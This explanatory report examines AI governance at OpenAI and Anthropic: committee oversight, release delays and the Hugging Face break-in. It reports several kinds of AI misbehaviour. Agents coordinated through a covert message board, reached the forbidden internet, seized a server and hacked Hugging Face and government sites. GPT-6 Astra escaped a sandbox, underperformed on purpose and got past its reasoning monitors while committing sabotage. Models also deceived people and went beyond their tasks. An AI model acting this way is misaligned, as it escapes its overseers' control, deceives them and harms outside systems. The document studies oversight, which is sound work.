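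None of this formally changed who briefs the committee. "Company leadership" had that job before, and the Preparedness Framework never assigned the reports to a Preparedness team. But it probably changed who pulls the findings together. If three specialists each write about one kind of risk, someone has to notice when a cyber result casts doubt on a biological safeguard, for example because the model could break into the system that monitors its users. That person is now presumably Jain or the chair of the advisory group, but OpenAI has not said.

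The new arrangement could also improve the briefings. The Next Web pointed out that warnings can fail to get beyond a central risk team, while specialists who work alongside the engineers may understand a model better. But these specialists may find it harder to criticise their colleagues' work. An outsider would need briefing papers from before and after July to tell which effect was stronger.

### GPT-6 Astra from first warning to release

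OpenAI wrote publicly about Astra's safety on 7 August, 18 August, 1 September and 3 September 2026. It did not mention the committee in the first three posts or in the safety overview it published on launch day. The committee may still have been involved, because companies rarely describe board business in technical announcements. Everything below about its role is therefore either inferred or unknown.

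OpenAI had already slowed its research by August, after other OpenAI models broke out in July and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Michael Dalton, an OpenAI engineer, said at a security conference early in August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused some of the work on Astra and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release. There is no comparable public statement that anyone had informed Kolter. With so little time, the full committee seems unlikely to have met before the announcement,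 but OpenAI could easily have phoned the chair. OpenAI has not said whether it used the fast track.

The finding also raised the question of whether OpenAI was keeping its commitment to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not done so, and Not For Private Gain accused it of improvising. OpenAI could answer that it specified new controls at once and stopped whatever did not meet them. Whether it kept its commitment then depends on whether those controls were adequate. The committee can review that kind of decision, but there is no public information on whether it did.

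**On 18 August**, OpenAI disclosed more about the slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other Astra and cyber workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. According to Fortune (2026), the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had made them more urgent.

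OpenAI also said that when its monitors detect that a model may have crossed a critical security boundary, an alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It makes sense to leave directors out of a decision that must be made that quickly, but the committee could still ask for a list of such alerts afterwards, which would fit in the "regular reports" promised in 2024. OpenAI did not say whether the committee gets such a list, or whether it was told about the two-week pause while the pause was under way.

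On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run. It is unclear whether the committee could have stopped this, because the decision was about development and not a release. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said that the new safety and security requirements were in place, but it did not say who had approved the restart.

On **1 September**, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser, escaped its sandbox and run commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control. It refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

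OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. The framework asks the advisory group to make this judgment, but OpenAI wrote only "we believe," without naming the group. A careful director would have wanted to ask about the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse, and how many of those the other safeguards caught. OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers at first. This looks like a condition that an advisory group or a committee might impose, but nothing public shows that either did.

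A spokesperson told reporters that the launch was delayed by some weeks, partly because of the general pause after the Hugging Face incident and partly to allow extra time to make sure the launch was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). The spokesperson did not say who had asked for the extra time.

On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level. The company relied partly on monitors that read the model's written reasoning, but its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got past them while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI stressed that these tests were artificial and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall.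 Even so, a safety committee would particularly need to hear about these findings, because they showed that one of the protections the launch depended on had weakened.

Six days later, OpenAI revised the section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. It added that seeing no failures in testing did not prove the model reliable in other settings. If managers had briefed the committee from the launch-day text, the directors would have missed this fuller warning unless someone gave it to them separately.

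The clearest public claim about the committee's role in the launch is in 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news portal's article about Paul Christiano's appointment. It reported that the committee has the final say over new releases, including Astra, but this isn't evidence that the directors voted on Astra. The report also seems to conflict with the Preparedness Framework, under which management makes "all final decisions", though the restructuring agreements would explain the difference. According to the article, Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's safety incidents, and OpenAI had not answered questions about his position. Christiano joined the committee the week after the launch, so he could not have taken part in any review before it.

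Later in September, OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Between 7 October and 9 November, OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed an updated set of rules for model behaviour and several system card updates, but not the promised revision of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has not said whether the committee will have to approve the revision or will only be shown it.

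## Has OpenAI's committee ever delayed a release?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has delayed releases, according to its chair, Zico Kolter. He testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, he said, it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed the model. Not For Private Gain, which cites pages 2169 and 2170 of the trial transcript, reports that Kolter also said nobody had pushed back. None of OpenAI's announced delays has a known link to the committee.

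### What Kolter's testimony establishes

The two requests very likely happened. Kolter had some reason to make the committee sound effective, since it was his own and OpenAI's lawyers had called him to testify. But he was under oath, and the committee's minutes could disprove a false number.

It is less clear what made the two requests formal. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, left out Kolter's "sort of" and reported that the committee had "formally delayed" releases. "Sort of" may just be a habit of speech. But perhaps the committee had no set procedure for a delay, such as a recorded vote, and he was counting the two occasions that felt most official. If so, the two formal requests may not be clearly distinct from the "many other times".

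The committee gained its authority over launches in September 2024, so both requests probably came in the 20 months between then and his testimony. The delays of the summer and autumn of 2026 all came after he testified, so he can't have been referring to them.

Outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed, what it had found, how long the delays lasted, or what OpenAI changed before release. Kolter could truthfully call a hold a formal delay whether or not it made the model safer. The invented model from the first section, for example, had safeguards that failed in three attempts out of ten. If the committee held it for three days while staff finished a missing test, customers would get the same product slightly later. They would get a safer one if the committee held it for six weeks while engineers fixed the weakness.

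It would also help to know how many models the committee reviewed. Two delays would suggest a strict committee if it had reviewed five models, but a lenient one if it had reviewed fifty.

Managers apparently accepted every request from the committee, which is a good sign for its standing. But this also means that the committee's legal power to halt a release over management's objection seems to be untested.

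Not For Private Gain called the testimony encouraging but said it lacked details of when and why the committee had used its powers. In September 2026 it asked OpenAI to include those details in its first annual report on progress towards its mission, which the restructuring agreements require. Naming the two models and saying how many days they were delayed seems unlikely to do harm, now that OpenAI's own witness has described the delays in open court, though OpenAI might have good reason to keep a dangerous finding secret.

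### A delay that fits the dates

OpenAI publicly delayed at least one release during the relevant period. In July 2025, Altman announced that an open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download and run, would not be released the following week as planned, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). He said the team needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and he gave no new date. Aidan Clark, OpenAI's head of research, explained the caution by saying that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not withdraw the model once people had copied it.

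A safety committee would have had good reason to intervene here, because a later review could not have undone the release. The announced reason also resembles the requests for more data that Kolter described. But Altman presented the decision as the team's, and managers could easily have reached it without the committee. The delay might have resulted from one of the two formal requests, one of the informal ones, or neither.

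### Who decided on the delays of 2026?

In June 2026, Altman told staff that OpenAI would first offer its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners because the Trump administration had asked it to, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026). He wrote in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. He hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later and called the arrangement the fastest way to achieve it.

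The request grew out of talks with the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology. Earlier that month, the administration had used an emergency export control order to make Anthropic take two models offline. OpenAI therefore had reason to think that refusing could have worse consequences than a delay of a few weeks. SiliconANGLE reported that officials were worried about models that can find software flaws and break into secure systems, but it did not report any test result behind the request.

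This was a staggered release. Some customers got the model while others waited, and the government had something close to a right of approval over access for those waiting. The committee could still have reviewed GPT-5.6 or set conditions before the partners received it, but there is no public sign that it did either.

OpenAI's slowdown of GPT-6 Astra in August is the clearest case of management following a written rule, because the company said its Preparedness Framework required it, Axios reported. OpenAI estimated that security changes that month would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Managers were evidently willing to accept this large increase for safety, whether or not the committee urged them to.

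OpenAI later paused training a second time. On Friday 25 September, it disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. Hours later it paused training of its latest models, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

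The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. It did not say who "we" were. The committee might have been better suited to deciding when to resume than when to stop, since directors can review a list of new safeguards at their own pace but can't easily meet within hours. But as with the restart in August, it is unclear whether the committee had the power to keep training paused.

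### The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra

On Monday 28 September, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain, its head of safety, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its task without checking back for directions.

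These two faults are worse together. Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to tidy up a database, and the agent deletes old records the customer wanted to keep. The customer may be able to restore them from a backup if the agent reports the deletion, but if the agent hides it, the customer may not find out until the backup is gone too.

Outlets described the decision differently. Ray wrote that OpenAI would not release the model, while Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) called it a delay. Both descriptions make some sense, because OpenAI dropped this version but, according to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, planned to build later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model while working on the faults.

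The timing was awkward for the company because its annual developer conference, with Altman giving the main speech, was the next day, and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models. That makes a publicity stunt less likely, though some people were bound to suspect one. Jackson added that investors had been responding badly to talk of safety problems.

None of this shows who made the decision. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, and Jain explained the outcome. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive would normally make the final decision. CBS News attributed the decision only to OpenAI. Jackson called it "seemingly unilateral", but he meant that no government had taken part, so a decision by the committee would also have fit his description.

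It is also unclear which standard the model failed to meet. Deception is not one of the three dangerous capabilities that the framework tracks, so the model may have failed a standard that OpenAI has not published. The committee could act in such a case, because it can require safeguards even when a model's risks fall within the company's written limits. Paul Christiano had joined the committee less than three weeks earlier, and his field is close to evaluating whether models behave as intended. The committee's involvement is therefore plausible, but there is no direct evidence of it.

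On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, according to Jackson, it had created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to detect the simulation, so it might behave differently in real use. Still, OpenAI was holding back one model for going beyond its instructions while selling another with a similar problem. A committee member might reasonably have asked whether GPT-6 Astra needed new restrictions too.

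| Date | What OpenAI held back | Finding or reason | Announced decision-maker | Known role of the committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | An open-weight model | More safety tests needed, especially in high-risk areas | OpenAI, through Altman | None |
| June 2026 | Wide release of GPT-5.6 | Government vetting of customers; no test result reported | OpenAI, at the Trump administration's request | None |
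| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical cyber ability not ruled out | OpenAI, under its Preparedness Framework | None |
| Late September 2026 | Training of its latest models | Agents exceeded their instructions on government websites | OpenAI | None; its explicit power to halt covers only releases |
| 28 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and going beyond the task | OpenAI, through Jain | None |

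The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because the entry for the committee's two formal requests would also have been "None" until Kolter testified. He testified only because of a lawsuit about something else.

### Do few formal requests mean a weak committee?

Two formal requests in 20 months could be a sign that the committee rarely challenges management. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members are part-time directors. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, and the *OpenAI Report Card* argues that this gives them conflicting duties to the mission and to investors.

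Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also seemed to see safety as mainly the company's job. When a lawyer at the trial asked him whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he replied that the public benefit corporation "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a worrying sign of how OpenAI's leaders see the nonprofit. But his answer is only weak evidence about the committee, because the question was about research staff and a nonprofit can oversee safety without doing its own research.

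The opposite explanation is that the committee seldom has to act because it is strong. Managers who expect it to object would fix the problem or postpone the launch themselves before the directors met. Similarly, a US president may veto few bills because Congress avoids sending ones the president would reject.

A count of vetoes can't distinguish between these explanations, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose managers lose two weeks by fixing a fault early, but would lose eight if the committee formally delayed the release just before launch, because they would have to cancel announcements and disappoint customers. If *p* is the chance that the committee would delay the launch, skipping the fix loses them an expected 8*p* weeks. Managers who care only about speed will fix the fault early if 8*p* is more than 2, which means *p* is above 25%.

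If *p* is zero, managers skip the fix and the committee does nothing. If *p* is 90%, they fix the fault and the committee has nothing to object to. Outsiders would see no formal requests in either case, although only the second committee has made the product safer. At a value in between, such as 20%, managers would risk skipping the fix, and one launch in five would end in a formal delay.

The value of *p* also depends on what the committee learns. If it would act on 80% of the serious faults it knew about, but learns of only a quarter of all serious faults in time, *p* is 20%. Managers would then gamble even though the directors are strict. How well the threat of a veto restrains managers therefore depends on the committee's information, most of which comes from those managers.

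It is hard to credit the committee with the delays of 2026, because managers had other reasons to slow down that could have been enough without it. The government asked for the staggered release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's own rules required the Astra slowdown. The September pause came amid bad publicity and pressure from lawmakers, and the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra followed concerns from OpenAI's own researchers.

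The timing of the delays also counts modestly against the idea that managers were acting early to avoid a veto. The committee could delay launches from September 2024, and the restructuring agreements backed up its powers in October 2025. If fear of the committee were the main reason for caution, one might expect more public delays soon after those dates. Four of the five delays in the table came between June and September 2026, when incidents and political pressure were increasing. This evidence is only modest because the models were also becoming more dangerous, which would have made the committee more likely to object.

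Kolter's testimony suggests that the committee has some real influence, mostly through requests for information. If it were powerless, its questions would not have delayed models "many other times," and if managers always predicted its objections correctly, it would not have needed two formal requests. However, there is no known case in which it stopped a launch that managers were determined to go ahead with.

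### What evidence would tell them apart?

The most useful evidence would be the order of events in a particular case. If the committee's minutes showed that directors objected to GPT-6.1 Astra on, say, 20 September and managers dropped it on the 25th, the committee would deserve much of the credit. If managers decided first and told the directors afterwards, the committee might deserve none, though managers might also have acted because they expected an objection.

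Internal messages could help show whether the committee's power influenced managers in advance. An email warning that the committee would never accept a model's deception scores would be good evidence that it did. If the emails were only about the White House and the newspapers, the committee probably mattered less.

Comparing major and minor releases could also help show whether the committee influences managers. OpenAI promised in its *Update on safety and security practices* to brief the committee on "major" releases, so the committee may not look at smaller ones. If managers fixed similar faults more often before major releases, they might be trying to satisfy the committee. But major models are often more dangerous and attract more publicity, which would make managers careful anyway, so the comparison would have to account for both.

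The records of the two formal requests would also help, particularly if they showed what managers wanted to do before the committee spoke. A request to postpone a launch that was already running late would be weak evidence of the committee's influence. The evidence would be much stronger if managers had been ready to launch and then built a new safeguard that the committee demanded.

OpenAI could publish a list of the models the committee reviewed, the dates of the reviews, and the number of days each review added, without revealing anything dangerous. Researchers who welcomed the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra also wanted more openness. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made" and called for independent oversight. Andrea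 Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but noted that the company had not released enough information to judge how likely the model was to cause harm. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the hold was a close decision or one that almost any manager would have made.

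## What was the committee told about the Hugging Face incident?

By 21 July 2026, OpenAI was briefing the Safety and Security Committee on its response to the incident. It had realised the day before that its AI agents had probably broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Some OpenAI staff had been noticing warning signs since late May, but no known public source shows that anyone told the committee about them before the break-in. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so the case is a good test of whether bad news from internal testing reaches directors when no launch is coming up.

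### From the message board to the break-in

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. That spring, the company was training and testing models as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. It intended many of them to work alone, without internet access, in isolated environments called sandboxes. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on an internal server asking other agents to upload the file. Others found the note and added their own, and the server became an unplanned message board.

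By 26 May agents had also found a way onto the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and saw some of the internet access.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call responders traced the activity to a test of hacking ability and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route through the network. They advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted this decision.

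Heavy use by the agents crashed the server late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. Staff took the server offline, revoked the agents' access and fixed the weaknesses they had found. Rebuilding the server wiped the message board. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet with a new message board.

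Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests, and on 20 July its staff linked the company's agents to the break-in. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

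### How far did the warnings travel?

OpenAI wrote that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders in charge of incident response on 5 and 6 July. But one team had seen the message board in late May, and the on-call responders had identified it on 27 June. This information had apparently not reached managers or directors, so the leaders could not have briefed the committee on it.

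This doesn't explain the silence about the server. By 5 July responders knew it was compromised, and OpenAI reported the weakness to the software's maker the next day. Agents in a hacking test had been using the server in ways OpenAI had not intended, and staff were about to restart the tests. An executive might have thought the compromise too routine for the board, since a large technology company gets many security alerts and directors can't look into every crashed server, but a director could usefully have asked what else the agents had done there.

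At least one other warning reached OpenAI's top executives. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed them with concerns about poor monitoring of new models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no new security measures followed. The newspaper had seen the messages, but it is not known whether anyone forwarded them to the committee. This case is more worrying for the committee than the message board because top executives had the warning.

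The "regular reports" that OpenAI promised the committee in 2024 might also have come too late. The committee's meeting schedule is not public, so this example assumes a meeting every 91 days. If a warning is equally likely to come at any point between two meetings, the chance of a meeting before the break-in is the number of days between the warning and the break-in, divided by 91.

| Warning | Who noticed it | Days until the break-in began | Chance of a meeting in time |
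|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: message board and internet access | An internal team | 46 | 51% |
| 27 June: alert during the hacking test | On-call responders | 14 | 15% |
| 5 July: server compromised | Incident responders and their leaders | 6 | 7% |

Even if staff had put every warning in the next report, the directors would probably have missed the last two unless someone had phoned the chair, Zico Kolter.

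A phone call on 27 June might not have changed anything, because staff would probably have told Kolter what they had concluded, that the test could continue. But he could have asked a more general question, such as which tests were running without monitors that read the models' written reasoning. OpenAI already used these monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the attack. A director could have found that gap without understanding the server.

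### What OpenAI told the committee afterwards

In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure, even though this would slow its research. It also said it was "regularly briefing our Safety and Security Committee on these controls and their impact". OpenAI had connected its agents to the break-in only the day before, so there can hardly have been more than a few briefings by then. OpenAI did not say that the briefings covered how staff had handled the earlier warnings, though the directors could have asked about that.

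On 24 July a spokesperson said OpenAI was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI (2026) put the same promise at the top of its July announcement and later replaced it with a link to the findings.

OpenAI described the committee's role differently on 28 July, saying it would go over the review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group after completing it. The committee may have supervised the work and then examined the result. But if it only examined the result, its role was much weaker, because the directors would have been reading a finished account by the company whose decisions they were supposed to judge.

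The technical report of 26 August doesn't make clear which it was. OpenAI mentioned the committee only in the closing paragraph of its plan of action. It wrote that the investigation and repairs had "been subject to review through OpenAI's established safety governance processes", and then described in general terms what the advisory group and the committee do. It gave no date for any review by the committee and didn't report any questions or conclusions from the directors. It did say that the response teams had reported regularly to executive leadership. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day, doesn't mention the committee.

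OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, to investigate, but limited them to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). All three warnings in the table came before that period. The investigators also concentrated on how the agents had behaved rather than on who at OpenAI told whom.

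Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's postmortem included essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The criticism is fair because OpenAI published what the on-call responders decided on 27 June but not why. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the responders misunderstood the danger or felt unable to stop a test that others wanted to finish.

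### A model that was never going to launch

On 21 July OpenAI called the main model in the attack "pre-release". A week later, it clarified that the model was a research prototype "never intended for public release". The prototype would therefore never have had a launch review, where directors could have asked what it had done in testing. The committee's explicit power to halt releases did not apply to it, and neither did OpenAI's promise to brief the committee on major releases.

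A launch review can also miss the danger in a model that OpenAI does sell. OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, with protections that it left out of the hacking tests. OpenAI later found that its standard ChatGPT setup could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. Directors who saw only results for the customer version could reasonably have approved it while OpenAI's staff were running a much more dangerous version.

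The Preparedness Framework's rules on internal use may not have covered the prototype either, because only a few OpenAI staff used it, and they used it for research. A model can evidently do serious damage outside the company even if few people inside the company use it.

The restructuring agreements are broader, since they extend the committee's oversight to "model development and deployment". Development ordinarily includes training and testing, so the committee was responsible for overseeing how OpenAI isolated and monitored its tests and decided when to restart them. OpenAI could not easily argue that the lack of a pending launch put the warnings outside the committee's remit.

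But the agreements set no deadlines for reporting, and managers have fewer obvious occasions to brief the directors during development than at a launch. A launch has a date, test results and a decision to make. Development consists of many training runs and tests, most of which directors have no reason to hear about. For oversight of development to work, OpenAI would need to define in advance which events it must report, such as a model taking control of a computer it was not supposed to control.

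The committee's unpublished approval contract may already define such events, and it might also cover the decision to restart the tests on 7 July. The committee might reasonably want to approve a restart two days after staff had found a compromised server, though it could hardly approve every restarted test.

### The critics' case and OpenAI's reforms

Not For Private Gain considers the incident the most significant test so far of the restructuring agreements. In its view, OpenAI's staff made several safety and security decisions, including how to supervise an unreleased model of unknown ability, what to do when agents began coordinating, and how soon to resume testing. Safety and security is the one area where the nonprofit kept full control after the restructuring, so the coalition argues that the nonprofit must answer for those decisions.

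The coalition also calls the attack foreseeable and avoidable. It points to the decision of 27 June, the quick restart in July, and an employee's admission that "related incidents have been happening for a while". This argument is stronger for July than for May. In late May, a few notes on a server could have looked like a curiosity, and the agents later got out through a weakness nobody had known about. But after 5 July OpenAI knew its server had been an inadequate barrier, and it restarted the tests without the monitors.

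Not For Private Gain wrote that it did not know whether the committee had played any role in the events before the attack, or had heard about the earlier failures to contain the models. It asked OpenAI how it had kept the committee informed as staff discovered each incident, and how the directors had responded. It also doubted that the committee had the resources to oversee such incidents.

OpenAI accepts part of the criticism. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that weaknesses in how it responded to and passed on early warning signs contributed to it. It is revising its incident response plan to set out which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. It will also test how well models behave throughout their development, including models it uses only internally.

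OpenAI now requires monitors that read the model's reasoning during all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It estimated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after studying the attack, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how well the monitors would catch unfamiliar misbehaviour.

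These reforms address what went wrong among the staff. Clearer rules would probably have required the responders on call on 27 June to involve more senior people, who might have stopped the test. But the published plan has no step for telling the committee. Responders could still report a serious incident to executives who don't pass it on, as may have happened with the employees' emails. OpenAI could fix this by requiring someone to tell the committee's chair about the most severe incidents within a day, and it may already have such a rule internally.

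### Records that could settle it

State attorneys general demanded on 4 August that OpenAI preserve its records on the incident (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). The demand included anything about oversight of the safety of its tests, and any complaints or recommendations about additional safeguards. Briefings to the committee and the emails that the New York Times described would presumably count.

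Directors who want an account that hasn't come through managers could also talk to the three dismissed safety researchers who wrote to the committee in October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three had helped investigate the attack.

California sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of testing models without proper oversight when it knew they were dangerous, and of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted letters. OpenAI replied that its efforts to understand the problem had been extensive and transparent, and that the lawsuit singled it out for something every major AI developer had experienced.

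Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the lawsuit names both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants. The committee belongs to the Foundation's board, so the state could seek its minutes as evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The minutes should show how many of the 80-plus incidents the directors had heard about, and when.

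## What can Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust do?

Anthropic's board of directors can stop a launch because it appoints the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and can dismiss him. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors and advises them. As far as the public documents show, the Trust has no general right to block a model, but its approval is required when Anthropic justifies going ahead by arguing that other companies' models already pose much of the danger.

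### Where the Trust's power comes from

When it closed a fundraising round in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create a class of shares called Class T, and gave all of them to the Trust. These shares carry no claim on profits, but they let the Trust elect and remove a set number of directors. Other shareholders have no vote in those elections.

The Trust gained its board majority in stages. At first it could elect one of five directors, and this was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company met certain milestones, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The board later grew to seven, with four seats for the Trust. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and that its appointees were now a majority. Ewan Kingston, a business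 ethics professor, quoted the announcement and said the Trust "kinda" elects most of the board.

The majority soon lapsed in practice. Jay Kreps, who held another of the Trust's seats, resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an analysis by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by others. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the board had split evenly that summer over whether to delay a model, Amodei, as chief executive, would probably have decided. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

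The Trust has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors in consultation with Anthropic. In late October 2026 it had four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair), Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs.

Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that this could help preserve the company's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. He called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

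### Who sits on the board?

The table gives the board as it stood in October 2026, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

| Director | Other role | Who filled the seat before the share offering | Who fills it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | Common shareholders | Shareholders generally, with 50.1% of votes held by the founders' company |
| Daniela Amodei | President; chairs the board | Common shareholders | Same |
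| Yasmin Razavi | None reported | Investors with voting preferred shares | Same |
| Reed Hastings | Lead independent director | The Trust | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Safety and risk committee | The Trust | The Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Safety and risk committee | The Trust | The Trust |
| Vacant on 7 October | | The Trust | The Trust |

Anthropic did not mention the Trust when it announced Liddell's appointment, but loops worked out by elimination that his seat must be one of the Trust's.

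The board's safety and risk committee, which helps oversee the safety and security of models, had two members in October, Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. OpenAI's committee can halt a release itself, but there is no public sign that Anthropic's can. The Trust elected both members, so they are still the obvious people for trustees to approach if they are worried about a model.

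The board does not have to vote on every launch. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement that they defer to the board. But directors of a Delaware company can overrule its managers whenever a majority wants to, so the board could hold back a particular model or require its consent for every launch.

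### What the trustees can do themselves

Anthropic has added to the trustees' role since 2023, mostly through its own safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July. Version 3.2, released in April, let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report, the document in which Anthropic makes its case about how dangerous its models are and whether their protections are sufficient. According to Anthropic, that version also gave the trustees the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers and formally required the company to brief the Trust regularly.

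| Decision | The Trust's part in it |
|---|---|
| Who fills four of the seven board seats | Decides, with an extra approval needed for one seat |
| Changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy | The board consults it, then decides |
| Whether outsiders review a Risk Report | Can request a review |
| Which outsiders review it | Approves Anthropic's choice |
| Transfer of a sufficiently capable model, or of most of the company's shares | Gets advance notice, under the charter in force before the offering |
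| Going ahead because rivals' models already pose similar risks | Must approve the Risk Report, as must the board |
| An ordinary launch | Can advise |

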